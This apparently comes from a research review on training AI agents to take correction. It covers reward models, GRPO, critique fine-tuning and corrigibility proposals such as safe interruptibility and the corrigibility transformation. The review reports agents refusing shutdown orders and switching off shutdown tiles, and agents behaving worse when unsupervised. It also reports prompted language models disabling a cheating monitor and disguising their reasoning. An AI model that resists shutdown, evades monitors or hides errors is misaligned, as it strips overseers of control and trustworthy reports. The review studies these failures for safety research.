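A rater who has studied two long trajectories knows much more than which one is better, but a ranking records only that preference. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to preserve more of the rater's knowledge by training reward models on written assessments. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger Claude model, standing in for a human expert, discussed the merits of each story or plan at length and gave it a score.

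Training directly on the expert's scores worked well but took on the order of 100,000 assessments, far more than human experts could supply. Ye and Benton therefore replaced the expert with a reward model based on the same model they were training. When they gave this reward model only the expert's grading instructions, training achieved 8% of the possible improvement for the stories and 39% for the research plans. After that, further training raised the reward model's scores while the expert's scores fell. This is called over-optimisation, where the model being trained learns to produce work that the reward model scores highly but the expert does not.

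To counter this, they updated the reward model during training. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed new work by the current version of the writer, and the reward model learned to reproduce the expert's reasoning and score. For the stories, 20,000 assessments at the start and 10,000 at each update gave the full improvement, while 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update gave about 80% of it. For the research plans, the smaller numbers were enough for the full improvement.

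The expert's written comments made a large difference. When the reward model for stories learned only from the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every refresh, even with the largest amount of data. But when it learned only from the comments, it did as well as a reward model that had both, given the same number of assessments. Putting the expert's feedback into the reward model's prompt, without further training, achieved only about 35% of the possible improvement.

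People who correct agents often write explanations already, and they could add a note on how the agent responded. These notes might be good training data for a reward model that scores uptake. The refreshes would matter here too, because an agent's failures change as it learns. A reward model that can detect an agent still using the old account number may later miss that the agent reinstated the hotel room for the wrong dates. However, the expert in these experiments was a model, the tasks involved no tools, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They have shown that written feedback can make a reward model last longer, but not that a reward model can judge a forty-step trajectory.

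### When no attempt succeeds

The reward must also distinguish between attempts. Ye and Benton used a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a developer sends the travel agent the wrong-account message and lets it continue eight times from the same point. A run earns 1 if it uses the correction and succeeds, and 0 otherwise. If three runs succeed, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The advantage of each run is its reward minus this mean:

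- for each of the three successful runs, 1 − 0.375 = +0.625
- for each of the five failed runs, 0 − 0.375 = −0.375

Training makes the words and tool calls in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Many versions of the method also divide the numbers by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.484, which gives about +1.29 and −0.77. The division changes the size of the update for this task but not its direction.

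Every word the agent wrote in a run receives the same advantage. If a successful run began with a long apology, training reinforces the apology along with the repair. This effect should average out over many groups if apologies are as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

If none of the eight runs succeeds, the mean is zero, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the reward. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is:

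1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

An agent that succeeds in 1% of runs learns from only 7.7% of groups. At a success rate of 10%, it learns from 57%. This is why developers often begin with supervised examples. The examples only need to make the agent succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have successes to reinforce, even if it is still not good at using corrections.

Partial credit for uptake can also provide a signal on tasks that are still too hard for the agent to complete. Suppose all eight runs fail to repair the first account, but two of them leave the hire car alone, and the developer gives those two 0.25 each. The mean is now 0.0625, so the two better runs have an advantage of +0.1875 and the other six have −0.0625.

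Lucky retries would rarely earn a reward if the agent trained on tasks that it can hardly ever complete without the correction, like the web tasks in which a user revised a detail. Subtracting the agent's success rate without the correction would not help in GRPO, because the same number would come off every reward in the group, and GRPO already subtracts the group's mean.

The same arithmetic shows when a flawed reward model does harm. Under simplifying assumptions, Ye and Benton derive that a small training step changes the average score the expert gives roughly in proportion to the average of the expert's reward multiplied by the reward model's advantage. Suppose the reward model scores three of the eight runs higher than the rest, as above. If the expert approves of two of those three and one of the other five, the sum is 2 × 0.625 − 0.375 = +0.875, so training should help. If the expert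 approves of one of the three and three of the five, the sum is 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = −0.5, so training should make the agent worse. In practice, Ye and Benton found that the expert's score sometimes fell even when the expert and the reward model still agreed overall.

### Letting an expert take over

The simplest supervised examples are recordings of an expert, often a stronger model, completing the task well. But an expert rarely makes mistakes such as opening the wrong account, so its recordings contain little about what to do after one. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that this gap grows after a small early mistake. The mistake puts the agent in a situation the expert never faced, and because the agent reads its whole history before each step, every later step makes the situation less familiar.

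In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have a weaker model, the student, start a programming task and hand it to a stronger model, the expert, after a random number of turns, up to 30. The expert receives the student's history and finishes the task without being told that another model took the earlier steps. In one example, the student spends 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the expert then finds and fixes. Lauffer and colleagues keep a run only if the repaired program passes its tests, and they train the student only on the expert's part.

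Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, at first solved 31.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%. Training instead on a similar number of runs, 961 with a handover and 2,000 without, raised it to 40.0%. A rival model trained only on expert runs had a published score of 40.2%, but it reached 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it. The comparison within their setup is therefore more informative than the ranking against other models.

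The handover worked only with careful selection of the training data. Training the larger student on its own part of each run as well lowered its score to 31.8%, which erased almost the whole gain. It was also necessary to remove runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times or read files more than 20 times in a row, even though some of these runs had passed all the tests. Without this filter, the larger student reached 36.4%, and a smaller one, tested on a different set of tasks, did worse than before training.

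The student never receives a correction in these runs, despite the name "on-policy expert corrections". It learns how an expert would continue from a bad start, which is useful to an agent that has just found out it is in the wrong account. But it gets no practice in reading a message and working out which earlier steps the message undermines. A developer could add that practice by inserting a correction at the handover and having the expert respond to it, though Lauffer and colleagues did not try this.

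### Training on critiques

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did include a message that something was wrong. In their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), a student model attempts tasks while an expert model reviews every step. When the expert finds a mistake, it writes a short critique and the action the student should have taken. Unlike the student, the expert can see the correct solution and the criteria for success.

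Each step then becomes a training pair, which consists of a context for the model to read and a response for it to reproduce:

- for a correct step, (hₜ, aₜ)
- for a mistaken step, (hₜ ∘ aₜ ∘ ρ, cₜ ∘ ãₜ)

Here hₜ is the history before step t, aₜ is the student's action, cₜ is the critique, ãₜ is the corrected action, and ∘ joins texts together. ρ is a fixed message telling the student that a coach has flagged its last action and asking it to explain the mistake and take the correct action. For the travel agent, the context might end with its decision to open the first Anna Berg's account, followed by this message. The target response might be "I chose an account without checking which customer was meant", followed by a question to the employee.

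The training objective is a weighted sum over these pairs, in which q is the context and y the response:

L = −Σ w(q, y) Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | q, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The inner sum measures how improbable each token of the response is under the model, given everything before it. The weight w is 1 for mistaken steps and 0.1 for correct ones. When Zeng and colleagues raised the weight for correct steps to 0.5, success on customer-service tasks fell from 46.6% to 39.4% for one student and from 60.3% to 54.7% for another, perhaps because the many correct steps outweighed the critiques. Leaving out the correct steps altogether reduced the second student's success to 53.2%, and it seems that a model trained only on its mistakes gets worse at the ordinary steps that make up most of a run.

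They tested four students on two sets of tasks not used in training. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, the agent follows written rules while using a company's booking or order system to help a simulated customer. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that meets a request. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded. "Action only" replaces the mistake with the corrected action, so the student never sees its error. "Error kept, action only" keeps the error and the coach's message but has no critique.

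| Tasks and student | Untrained | CAFT | Error kept, critique only | Error kept, action only | Action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
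| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

CAFT beat "action only" in all eight rows, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The gain was 27.3 points for Nemotron on WebShop and averaged 5.6 points across the other seven rows. Training on the critique alone also beat training on the corrected action alone in every row where the student saw its error. Agents seem to learn more from explaining an error than from copying the corrected action.

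The critiques worked better when the expert knew things that the student didn't. In a test with the three smaller students on τ²-Bench, the expert could not see the solution and the criteria. Its critiques still raised success above the untrained level, but the students finished 7.5 points lower on average than with a fully informed expert. Gemma 4 E2B reached only 34.2% with the less informed expert's critiques, slightly less than with corrected actions from a fully informed expert. The benefit of the expert's extra knowledge is encouraging for corrections from users, who often know something the agent cannot find out, such as which Anna Berg they meant.

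However, Zeng and colleagues test CAFT agents without giving them critiques. The results show that agents make fewer mistakes after training on past corrections, but not whether they respond better to new corrections. In a further experiment, the expert watched the agents during the test and replaced any action it considered wrong. On WebShop, Nemotron needed 5.99 replacements per run before CAFT and 2.66 after it. But since the expert imposed its own action, the agent could not ignore the correction, so the experiment doesn't measure uptake. With this help, the CAFT agents succeeded more often than the untrained ones on τ²-Bench but less often on WebShop. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the mistakes the expert missed on WebShop had become more serious.

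CAFT may still have taught the agents something about uptake, because they practised responding to the coach's message thousands of times. Researchers could find out by sending that message to trained and untrained agents during a test and comparing their next actions. Even if the trained agents did learn uptake, they might not have learned to repair damage. Zeng and colleagues point out that the corrected action is what the student should have done instead of the mistake, not what it should do afterwards. The training context stops before the result of the mistaken action. If the student has just cancelled a flight by mistake, the target response may be to ask for the customer's address, as if the flight were still booked.

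CAFT seems to be useful preparation for reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues ran 300 steps of GRPO on τ²-Bench tasks from three starting points: the untrained Nemotron model, a version trained on complete expert runs, and a version trained with CAFT. The CAFT version finished around 5% ahead of both others on held-out tasks, and it matched the untrained model's best result after about 60 steps. The version trained on expert runs earned more reward than the untrained one during training but did no better on held-out tasks, so supervised examples can raise the reward without preparing the agent for new tasks. This was a single case study with one small model.

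Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, worked with corrections written by people. One of their agents had to list the institutions behind a scientific paper and forgot to remove duplicates, so a person wrote a one-line hint about it. A script or a model then found other steps with the same mistake. The agent, with the hint in its prompt, produced better actions for those steps, and training taught it to produce the same actions without the hint:

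π_new(a | s) ≈ π_old(a | s, h)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and h is the hint. After three rounds, an agent based on Llama 3 outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on questions that required it to look up information with tools. The procedure is meant to make hints unnecessary, but it works only if the agent already follows them. In the first round, Alakuijala and colleagues left about a tenth of the initial hints in the prompts to protect general skills such as paying attention to the prompt. Training on past corrections could otherwise make an agent less attentive to new ones.

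### Training on simulated interruptions

The most direct approach would be to interrupt an agent during training and reward it based on how it responds. A developer could do this with Zou and colleagues' replay method, which inserts a message partway through a recorded run. The developer could let the agent continue eight times from that point, score each continuation and train the agent on the differences in score. Zou and colleagues use the method only for evaluation, and published studies that train tool-using agents on such interruptions are hard to find.

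The dialogues of Klissarov and colleagues come closest to teaching an agent to use corrections, since they train a model to use feedback it has not seen before. Their formal description allows the model to call tools, but in their experiments it only writes text, so a wrong attempt leaves nothing to undo. Zeng and colleagues mention two methods that also give agents feedback during the run. In Critique-Guided Improvement, an agent learns to revise a proposed action after a critic comments on it, which is easier than correcting several completed actions. In CAST, an agent that calls tools takes a critic's verdicts into account.

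None of the training experiments described above measures uptake. They report accuracy, task success or the number of errors, all of which can improve while an agent still ignores some corrections. To measure uptake, researchers would have to list which later actions each correction requires and which it rules out, then check the agent's tool calls against that list. They would also need to run the same tasks without the corrections, because otherwise an agent that was about to notice the second Anna Berg by itself would be counted as having followed the correction.

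## What else does such a reward encourage?

A developer who wants an agent to accept corrections could reward it directly for doing so. Suppose a finished task earns 1 and each accepted correction earns another 0.3. A travel agent that books the right flight on the first try earns 1. If it books the wrong flight and fixes it when the customer objects, it earns 1.3. If it makes and fixes three such mistakes, it earns 1.9.

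The agent doesn't have to plan this. Suppose that three of eight runs happen to contain a mistake and an accepted correction. The mean reward is 1.1125, so GRPO gives those three runs an advantage of +0.1875 and the five clean runs −0.1125. Training makes both the mistakes and the accepted corrections more likely.

The developer might instead subtract 0.3 from the reward for each correction, reasoning that a correction is a sign of an error. A run with one correction then earns 0.7. If the agent can hide a mistake, and a hidden mistake gets past the final check with probability h, hiding earns h on average. Hiding therefore earns more reward whenever h is above 0.7, or above 1 − c for a penalty of c. Without a penalty, hiding gains nothing as long as the correction lets the agent finish the task. But an agent that obeys an order to stop earns nothing, so avoiding the order earns more for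 any h above zero, even without a penalty.

### Small agents under these rewards

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained small neural networks under rewards of this kind. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target worth 32 points. On the way it must step on a tile that sends a shutdown order 90% of the time. It can refuse the order, or first press a button that switches the tile off. Another tile sends unauthorised shutdown signals, which the agent is supposed to disable. The table shows what the agents did when both tiles were active, with counts calculated from Hudson's percentages.

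| Reward | Accepted the order | Refused it | Switched the authorised tile off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 4 of 64 | 50 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Target, plus 2 for accepting | 4 of 64 | 50 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Target, plus 128 for accepting | 6 of 64 | 48 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Target only, refusal impossible | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 40 of 64 |

Making refusal impossible did not produce a single accepted order. Most of those agents learned to press the button.

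The bonus of 128 should have made the agents step back onto the tile until an order came. None did, but they did not learn to accept orders either. Hudson had first trained all the agents on runs that refused every order, so they probably accepted too rarely for the bonus to have much effect.

A second experiment shows both problems. Agents earned a point for every fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that replaced the agent's policy with one that avoids unripe fruit. In the grid with the most fruit, agents that could refuse the update picked an average of 7.87 unripe fruits unsupervised and 7.82 supervised. Agents that could not refuse it picked 5.15 unsupervised but only 0.33 supervised, so they had learned to pick unripe fruit mostly when unsupervised. With a bonus of 64 for accepting updates, agents often ignored a ripe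 fruit next to them and went looking for a supervised one. According to an appendix, they never pursued updates as single-mindedly as the reward would justify.

These experiments use tiny networks in tiny simulated worlds. They show which behaviour the rewards favour, but a language model might take much longer to find that behaviour, or might find it sooner because it can read about the overseer.

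### Choosing better numbers

Some of the trouble comes from carelessly set rewards. A correct result should be worth more than a corrected error, which should be worth more than an error nobody notices. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this order in a model where a solver answers problems and an auditor decides which answers to flag. A correct answer is worth 1.0, a caught error 0.5 and a missed error −1.0. An outer program then searches for training rewards that lead the solver and auditor to produce the most value.

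With this order, erring on purpose no longer pays, but hiding still can. In their analysis, the solver earns r_A if it is correct or escapes an audit, and r_M if the auditor catches an error. It also gains Ω from giving a persuasive wrong answer. Honesty pays only if

p_audit · (r_A − r_M) > Ω

where p_audit is the probability of an audit. If Ω is 0.3 and the gap between the two rewards is 1, the auditor must check more than 30% of answers. If the developer widens the gap to 3, 10% is enough, so a heavy penalty looks like a cheap substitute for attention.

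However, the auditor also responds to incentives. Each audit has a cost, so auditing stops paying once errors are rare, and then errors pay again. At the point where neither side gains by changing, the solver's rate of honest answers is

(r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

Here r_catch is the auditor's reward for a catch, r_audit is the deduction for an audit, and r_fp is the deduction for a false alarm. The solver's penalty does not appear in this formula, so at that point a harsher penalty reduces the number of audits but doesn't change the number of errors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the rewards during training. They report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, but their agents answer problems and don't receive corrections partway through a task.

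A developer can also prevent the agent from influencing when corrections arrive. If eight continuations all start just after the same inserted correction, the agent can't get more reward by provoking that correction, so a bonus for carrying it out is fairly safe. This protection ends if the bonus also covers later corrections in the same run, or if the agent learns from real use, where people correct it when it makes mistakes.

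### Interruptions that do not affect learning

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning methods that give an agent no reason to prevent or seek interruptions. In their setting, an overseer interrupts by temporarily replacing the agent's actions. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns, despite the interruptions, the behaviour that would earn the most if nobody ever interrupted it again.

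Whether a method qualifies depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table or network Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move this estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action a′ available in the next situation s′
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), taking the action a′ that actually followed

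Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards, which this short example ignores. Suppose a route leads past an overseer who turns the agent back half the time. Continuing is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0. Q-learning values the route at 1, because continuing is the best next action whether or not the overseer allows it. Sarsa values the route at 0.5, the average of the two outcomes. If a detour hidden from the overseer is worth 0.8, Sarsa learns to take it and Q-learning doesn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen, not the one the overseer imposed.

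Even Q-learning is safely interruptible only under some conditions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the agent must explore enough and that the overseer must not interrupt it all the time. Otherwise, the agent never learns the value of the uninterrupted route.

Language models rarely learn by either method. RLHF and GRPO usually rely on policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions from high-scoring runs. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes make them so. Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that an agent trained simply to maximise the reward it actually receives has an incentive to avoid interruptions. It may steer towards situations where nobody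 can interrupt it, or make its behaviour look acceptable to whoever decides whether to interrupt it. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

They do not analyse language models, but GRPO also scores each run by what happened, even if the overseer stopped it. It should therefore favour runs in which the agent avoids being stopped. A developer could discard the interrupted runs, but then the agent would not be penalised for mistakes the overseer caught, and training would do little to remove them.

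Another obstacle, Hudson points out, is that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. But a language-model agent reads the correction in its prompt, so the signal is part of what it learns to respond to.

Safe interruptibility is also an odd goal for training an agent to act on correction. The agent learns as if the overrides had never happened, so it may repeat the mistake and the overseer may have to override it again. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent that ignores changes to its actions also fails to learn to avoid damaging itself.

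### Compensation and uncertainty

In *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the term, Soares and colleagues (2015) wrote that a corrigible agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the press, pass these properties on to any agent it creates, and otherwise pursue its task. They found it difficult to write a goal that meets all these conditions.

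Utility indifference is one attempt. It compensates the agent for being stopped, so that a stop is worth exactly as much to it as continuing:

reward if stopped = U_stop + (V_continue − V_stop)

U_stop is what the agent earns after the stop, V_stop is what it expected to earn after a stop, and V_continue is what it expected to earn without one. If the travel agent expects 1 for finishing and 0 for stopping, it receives 1 when the employee stops it. If it instead takes a detour that prevents the stop but loses 0.1, it now receives 0.9.

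The compensation has to be exact. If the agent receives 1.1, it gains by provoking a stop, and if it receives 0.8, it gains by taking the detour. The two original problems return whenever the estimates are wrong. Even exact compensation only makes the agent indifferent to being stopped, so it has no reason to repair a broken stop button or to tell the employee something that would make her press it.

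The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, assumes that an agent is uncertain about what a person wants. Suppose an agent wants whatever the employee wants, and thinks there is a 60% chance that cancelling a flight is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Cancelling at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent proposes the cancellation and lets her stop it, she stops it only when it would be bad for her, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent accepts the off switch because it can learn what she wants from her decision.

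The incentive disappears if the agent is certain what the person wants, and it weakens if her decisions are unreliable. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, cite later work showing that an agent with private information may resist a shutdown even if it shares the person's goals. Hudson objects that the game assumes an agent that already tries to serve the person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. An agent trained on a fixed reward might have no uncertainty about what the person wants.

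### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson proposes to change the reward so that a correction can neither cost the agent anything nor earn it anything extra. The construction has four parts:

1. The agent can refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for another way of preventing one, such as a detour to the button.
2. A critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, estimates how much each action would earn if the agent refused all updates. This estimate becomes the reward for the action, whether or not the agent actually refuses.
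3. The agent receives a small fixed bonus δ for every action in which it agrees to accept updates, even if none arrives.
4. The agent considers only the reward for its current action and receives it before the action takes effect.

In symbols, the new reward for action a is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a while refusing) + δ · [the agent accepts]

The bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. As a made-up example, suppose the target is worth 1, the detour reduces the reward by 0.1, a stop order arrives 90% of the time, and δ is 0.3.

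| Action | Original reward | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse a stop | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Go directly, accept a stop | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The agent now does best by going directly and accepting a stop. It also gains nothing by erring on purpose, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept correction, whether or not it needs any. If an uncorrected error would fail the task, making that error earns 0 + 0.3, while doing the task properly earns 1 + 0.3.

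The fourth part matters because the agent collects the bonus with every action. An agent that added up its bonuses over a whole run could earn more by making the run longer.

In the shutdown experiment, 57 of the 64 agents trained this way accepted the order, which is close to the maximum because the tile sends an order only 90% of the time. Two agents switched off the authorised tile. In the fruit experiment, the agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of episodes, depending on how much fruit there was. With the large bonus for accepting updates, the figure fell from 96% where fruit was plentiful to 74% where it was scarce.

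The theory depends on several assumptions. Blocking the channel in some other way must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or the agent may do it by accident or out of indifference. The original goal must not include its own survival. The critic's estimates must be good, and the agent must not be able to distort them. An action's consequences must not depend on the agent's goal, except for the chance that the goal survives. Hudson adds that an agent may do serious damage before anyone can send an update.

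An agent that plans as if no correction will ever succeed might also cancel the customer's old hotel room before finding a new one, because it does not allow for a stop between the two steps. The updates in the theory are changes to the goal and orders to shut down, not information such as "That's the wrong account".

Hudson also tested three language models, using prompts rather than training. The models were instructed to cheat on programming tasks that they could not pass otherwise. A monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected the cheating. The models also had a command that disabled the monitor. Kimi-K2.5 used it in 87.5% of tasks, GLM-5-Turbo in all of them and GPT-OSS-120B in 32.8%. With a prompt based on the transformation, the rates fell to 3.1% for Kimi and zero for the others. Attempts to disguise the reasoning, mostly by Kimi, also nearly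 disappeared.

This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The original prompt had told them to avoid getting caught. The drop may show only that the models follow instructions. A prompt that forbade disabling the monitor would have been a useful control.

### Training an agent to ask

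Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game is the most direct attempt to train language models in this area. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks, while an overseer either trusts it or checks. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study when an agent would submit to oversight that nobody can force on it.

The agent and the overseer share one reward, which falls by a large amount for each unsafe action and by a small amount for each question and each check. An unsafe action lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the overseer notices it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. Because questions also lower the reward, the agent doesn't gain by asking for corrections it doesn't need.

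In one scenario, a user asks the agent to give party guests access to a smart lock. The agent earns 30 points for completing the task, but it might admit the wrong people (an 80% risk of losing 40 points) or leave their access open forever (a 75% risk of losing 40). An agent that never asks can expect 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. One that always asks can expect about −18, since it loses 6 points at every step for a question and a check. Overman and Bayati give +21 for an agent that asks only at the two risky steps, but this seems to count one consultation instead of two and to leave out the 30% chance that the overseer halts the task at the first of those steps. Including both gives a figure between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still clearly the best of the three.

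They fine-tuned two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, one as the agent and one as the "human", on 114 scenarios of this kind and tested them on 30 others. Across ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This is good evidence that a reward can teach a language model when to ask, at least in new scenarios from the same collection. The prompt also helped, because it included an instruction to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action was risky.

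This result is not evidence that an agent will act on correction, because the agent only wrote "PLAY" or "ASK". When it asked and the overseer checked, the simulation carried out a safe step for it, so the agent never had to act on a correction or give up something it was trying to do. The shared reward also depends on a simulator that detects every unsafe action. Outside a simulator, developers may learn of a violation only if an overseer notices it, and then hiding violations can again earn the agent more reward.

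Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, acting alone can benefit the agent only if it doesn't make the human worse off. This is true almost by definition when both share the same reward, but it is difficult to write a reward that matches the human's.

### Making the agent indifferent to how long it runs

Thornley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, use a reward meant to stop agents from caring whether a run is long or short. The reward depends on how well the agent does for the run length it chose, and it is reduced each time the agent chooses the same length again.

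In a simplified version, a perfect run earns 1, and each time the agent chooses a length, the reward for choosing that length again is multiplied by 0.9. An agent that chooses the long run four times earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. If it chooses each length twice, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 3.8. Training therefore favours an agent that chooses between the lengths at random but performs well within each. The hope is that such an agent won't give up anything to avoid a shutdown, because a shutdown only makes the run shorter. The simple agents that Thornley and colleagues trained in grid worlds learned both to mix the lengths and to collect rewards effectively.

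Hudson, who proposes a competing method, objects to a later version of the idea in which the agent compares only outcomes of equal length. Such an agent may treat a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as certain and prepare for it. The approach may also reduce performance. A simpler limitation for mid-task correction is that switching to the other Anna Berg need not change the length of the run, so indifference to length gives the agent no reason to accept the switch.

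### Corrigibility as the only goal

The methods above add corrigibility to an agent that has some other goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training a model whose only goal is to keep a designated person, the principal, able to understand, correct and control it. The model would do useful work because the principal told it to. It would have no task of its own to protect from correction, and it would preserve itself only as long as the principal wanted to use it.

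The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. It proposes fine-tuning on examples of corrigible behaviour, reinforcement learning with a mathematical measure of corrigibility, and RLHF with reward models trained to recognise it. The plan is then to instruct the model to be helpful to other people and test whether a new order from the principal takes priority over the old ones. It also suggests that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because a model that wants to be correctable would help people find its remaining flaws.

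One of their examples fits the booking case well. An agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether its principal wants it open. It closes the door and tells the principal, because the door can be reopened but spoiled food can't be restored. By the same reasoning, the travel agent would ask before cancelling a flight it might not be able to rebook.

The training signal would still have to measure corrigibility, and any measure could encourage unintended behavior, as the 0.3 bonus did. The model may learn to ask for confirmation constantly if raters reward visible deference, or to leave mistakes for the principal to find if they reward it according to how often the principal redirects it. A model may also learn to appear corrigible while it is being observed, which Potham and Harms describe as a weakness of current training.

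A model with this single goal would also have no independent reason to refuse a harmful order. In one of their examples, an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they label the refusal not corrigible. They recommend certifying principals and adding technical limits on harmful actions. But a limit that still applies when the principal orders otherwise is either a second goal or an external restraint, so corrigibility alone would not make the agent safe.

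### Which incentives remain

| Remedy | What it removes in theory | What it assumes | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Learning to avoid or seek overrides | Q-learning or modified Sarsa, and a signal outside the agent's view of the world | Small trained agents |
| Utility indifference | Preferring to continue or to be stopped | Exact compensation | Mathematical analysis |
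| Off-switch game | Disabling the switch | An agent that shares the person's goals but is unsure of them | Mathematical analysis |
| Corrigibility transformation | Blocking or provoking updates | Free refusal, good value estimates and an agent that looks one action ahead | Small trained agents and prompted language models |
| Stochastic choice | Paying to avoid a shutdown | Indifference to length that persists in new situations | Small trained agents |
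| Oversight Game | Hiding harm and asking needlessly | A reward that counts every unsafe action | Fine-tuned language models that choose one word |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Protecting any other goal | Training that instils this goal and no other | Nothing yet |

None of these experiments trained a language model to accept, while using tools, a correction it could have resisted. For corrections that help with the task, a developer can avoid most of the trouble without any of the remedies by scoring the final state of the bookings and leaving the number of corrections out of the reward. That does not work for orders to stop, because an agent that obeys one gives up the reward for finishing. The transformation has the best experimental support for handling such orders, but only from agents crossing a small grid.

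## Would training in self-monitoring make agents take correction better?

The rewards discussed so far score what an agent does after somebody corrects it. Metacognitive training works on how the agent assesses its own progress before anyone corrects it. The hypothesis is that an agent that tracks its errors will recognise a valid correction more readily and identify more accurately what to change.

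The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided thinking into two levels, and *Meta-R1* (2025) applies their division to language models. The object level does the reasoning, while the meta-level monitors and controls it. The travel agent is monitoring its work when it notices that its search returned two Anna Bergs, and controlling it when it asks the employee which one she means. Someone who corrects the agent does part of the monitoring by pointing out that something is wrong, but the agent still has to find the faulty step and change course.

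Some made-up numbers show why the agent's own monitoring could still matter. Suppose the employee objects in 50% of cases when the account is wrong and in 1% of cases when it is right. Her objection then multiplies the odds of a wrong account by 50:

odds after = odds before × P(objection | wrong account) / P(objection | right account)

An agent that noticed the duplicate name might have estimated a 30% chance of a wrong account, and the objection should raise that to about 96%. An agent that never noticed, and estimated 0.1%, should raise its estimate only to about 5%. Based on its own low estimate, the overconfident agent would be reasonable to dismiss the correction, even though the correction is valid.

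Real models may not reason like this. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, overconfidence did not explain why models failed to use feedback. The argument also applies only to corrections that report an error. If the employee writes "Stop. The customer wants to keep her bookings", she isn't claiming that the agent made a mistake, so the agent's opinion of its own work is irrelevant.

### An outside mentor

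An explicit proposal for such training comes from a small project that began by interrupting agents from outside. *Do AI Agents Need Mentors?* (2025), by a group called the MURST Initiative, tests a method named Chain-Pattern Interrupt, which pauses an agent at points of uncertainty or danger and has a mentor prompt it to re-evaluate its course before continuing. The method is meant to break "reasoning lock-in", in which a small early misconception leads to a series of errors. In Vibe Check, the project's software, the mentor is a second language model, according to *vibe check mcp server*.

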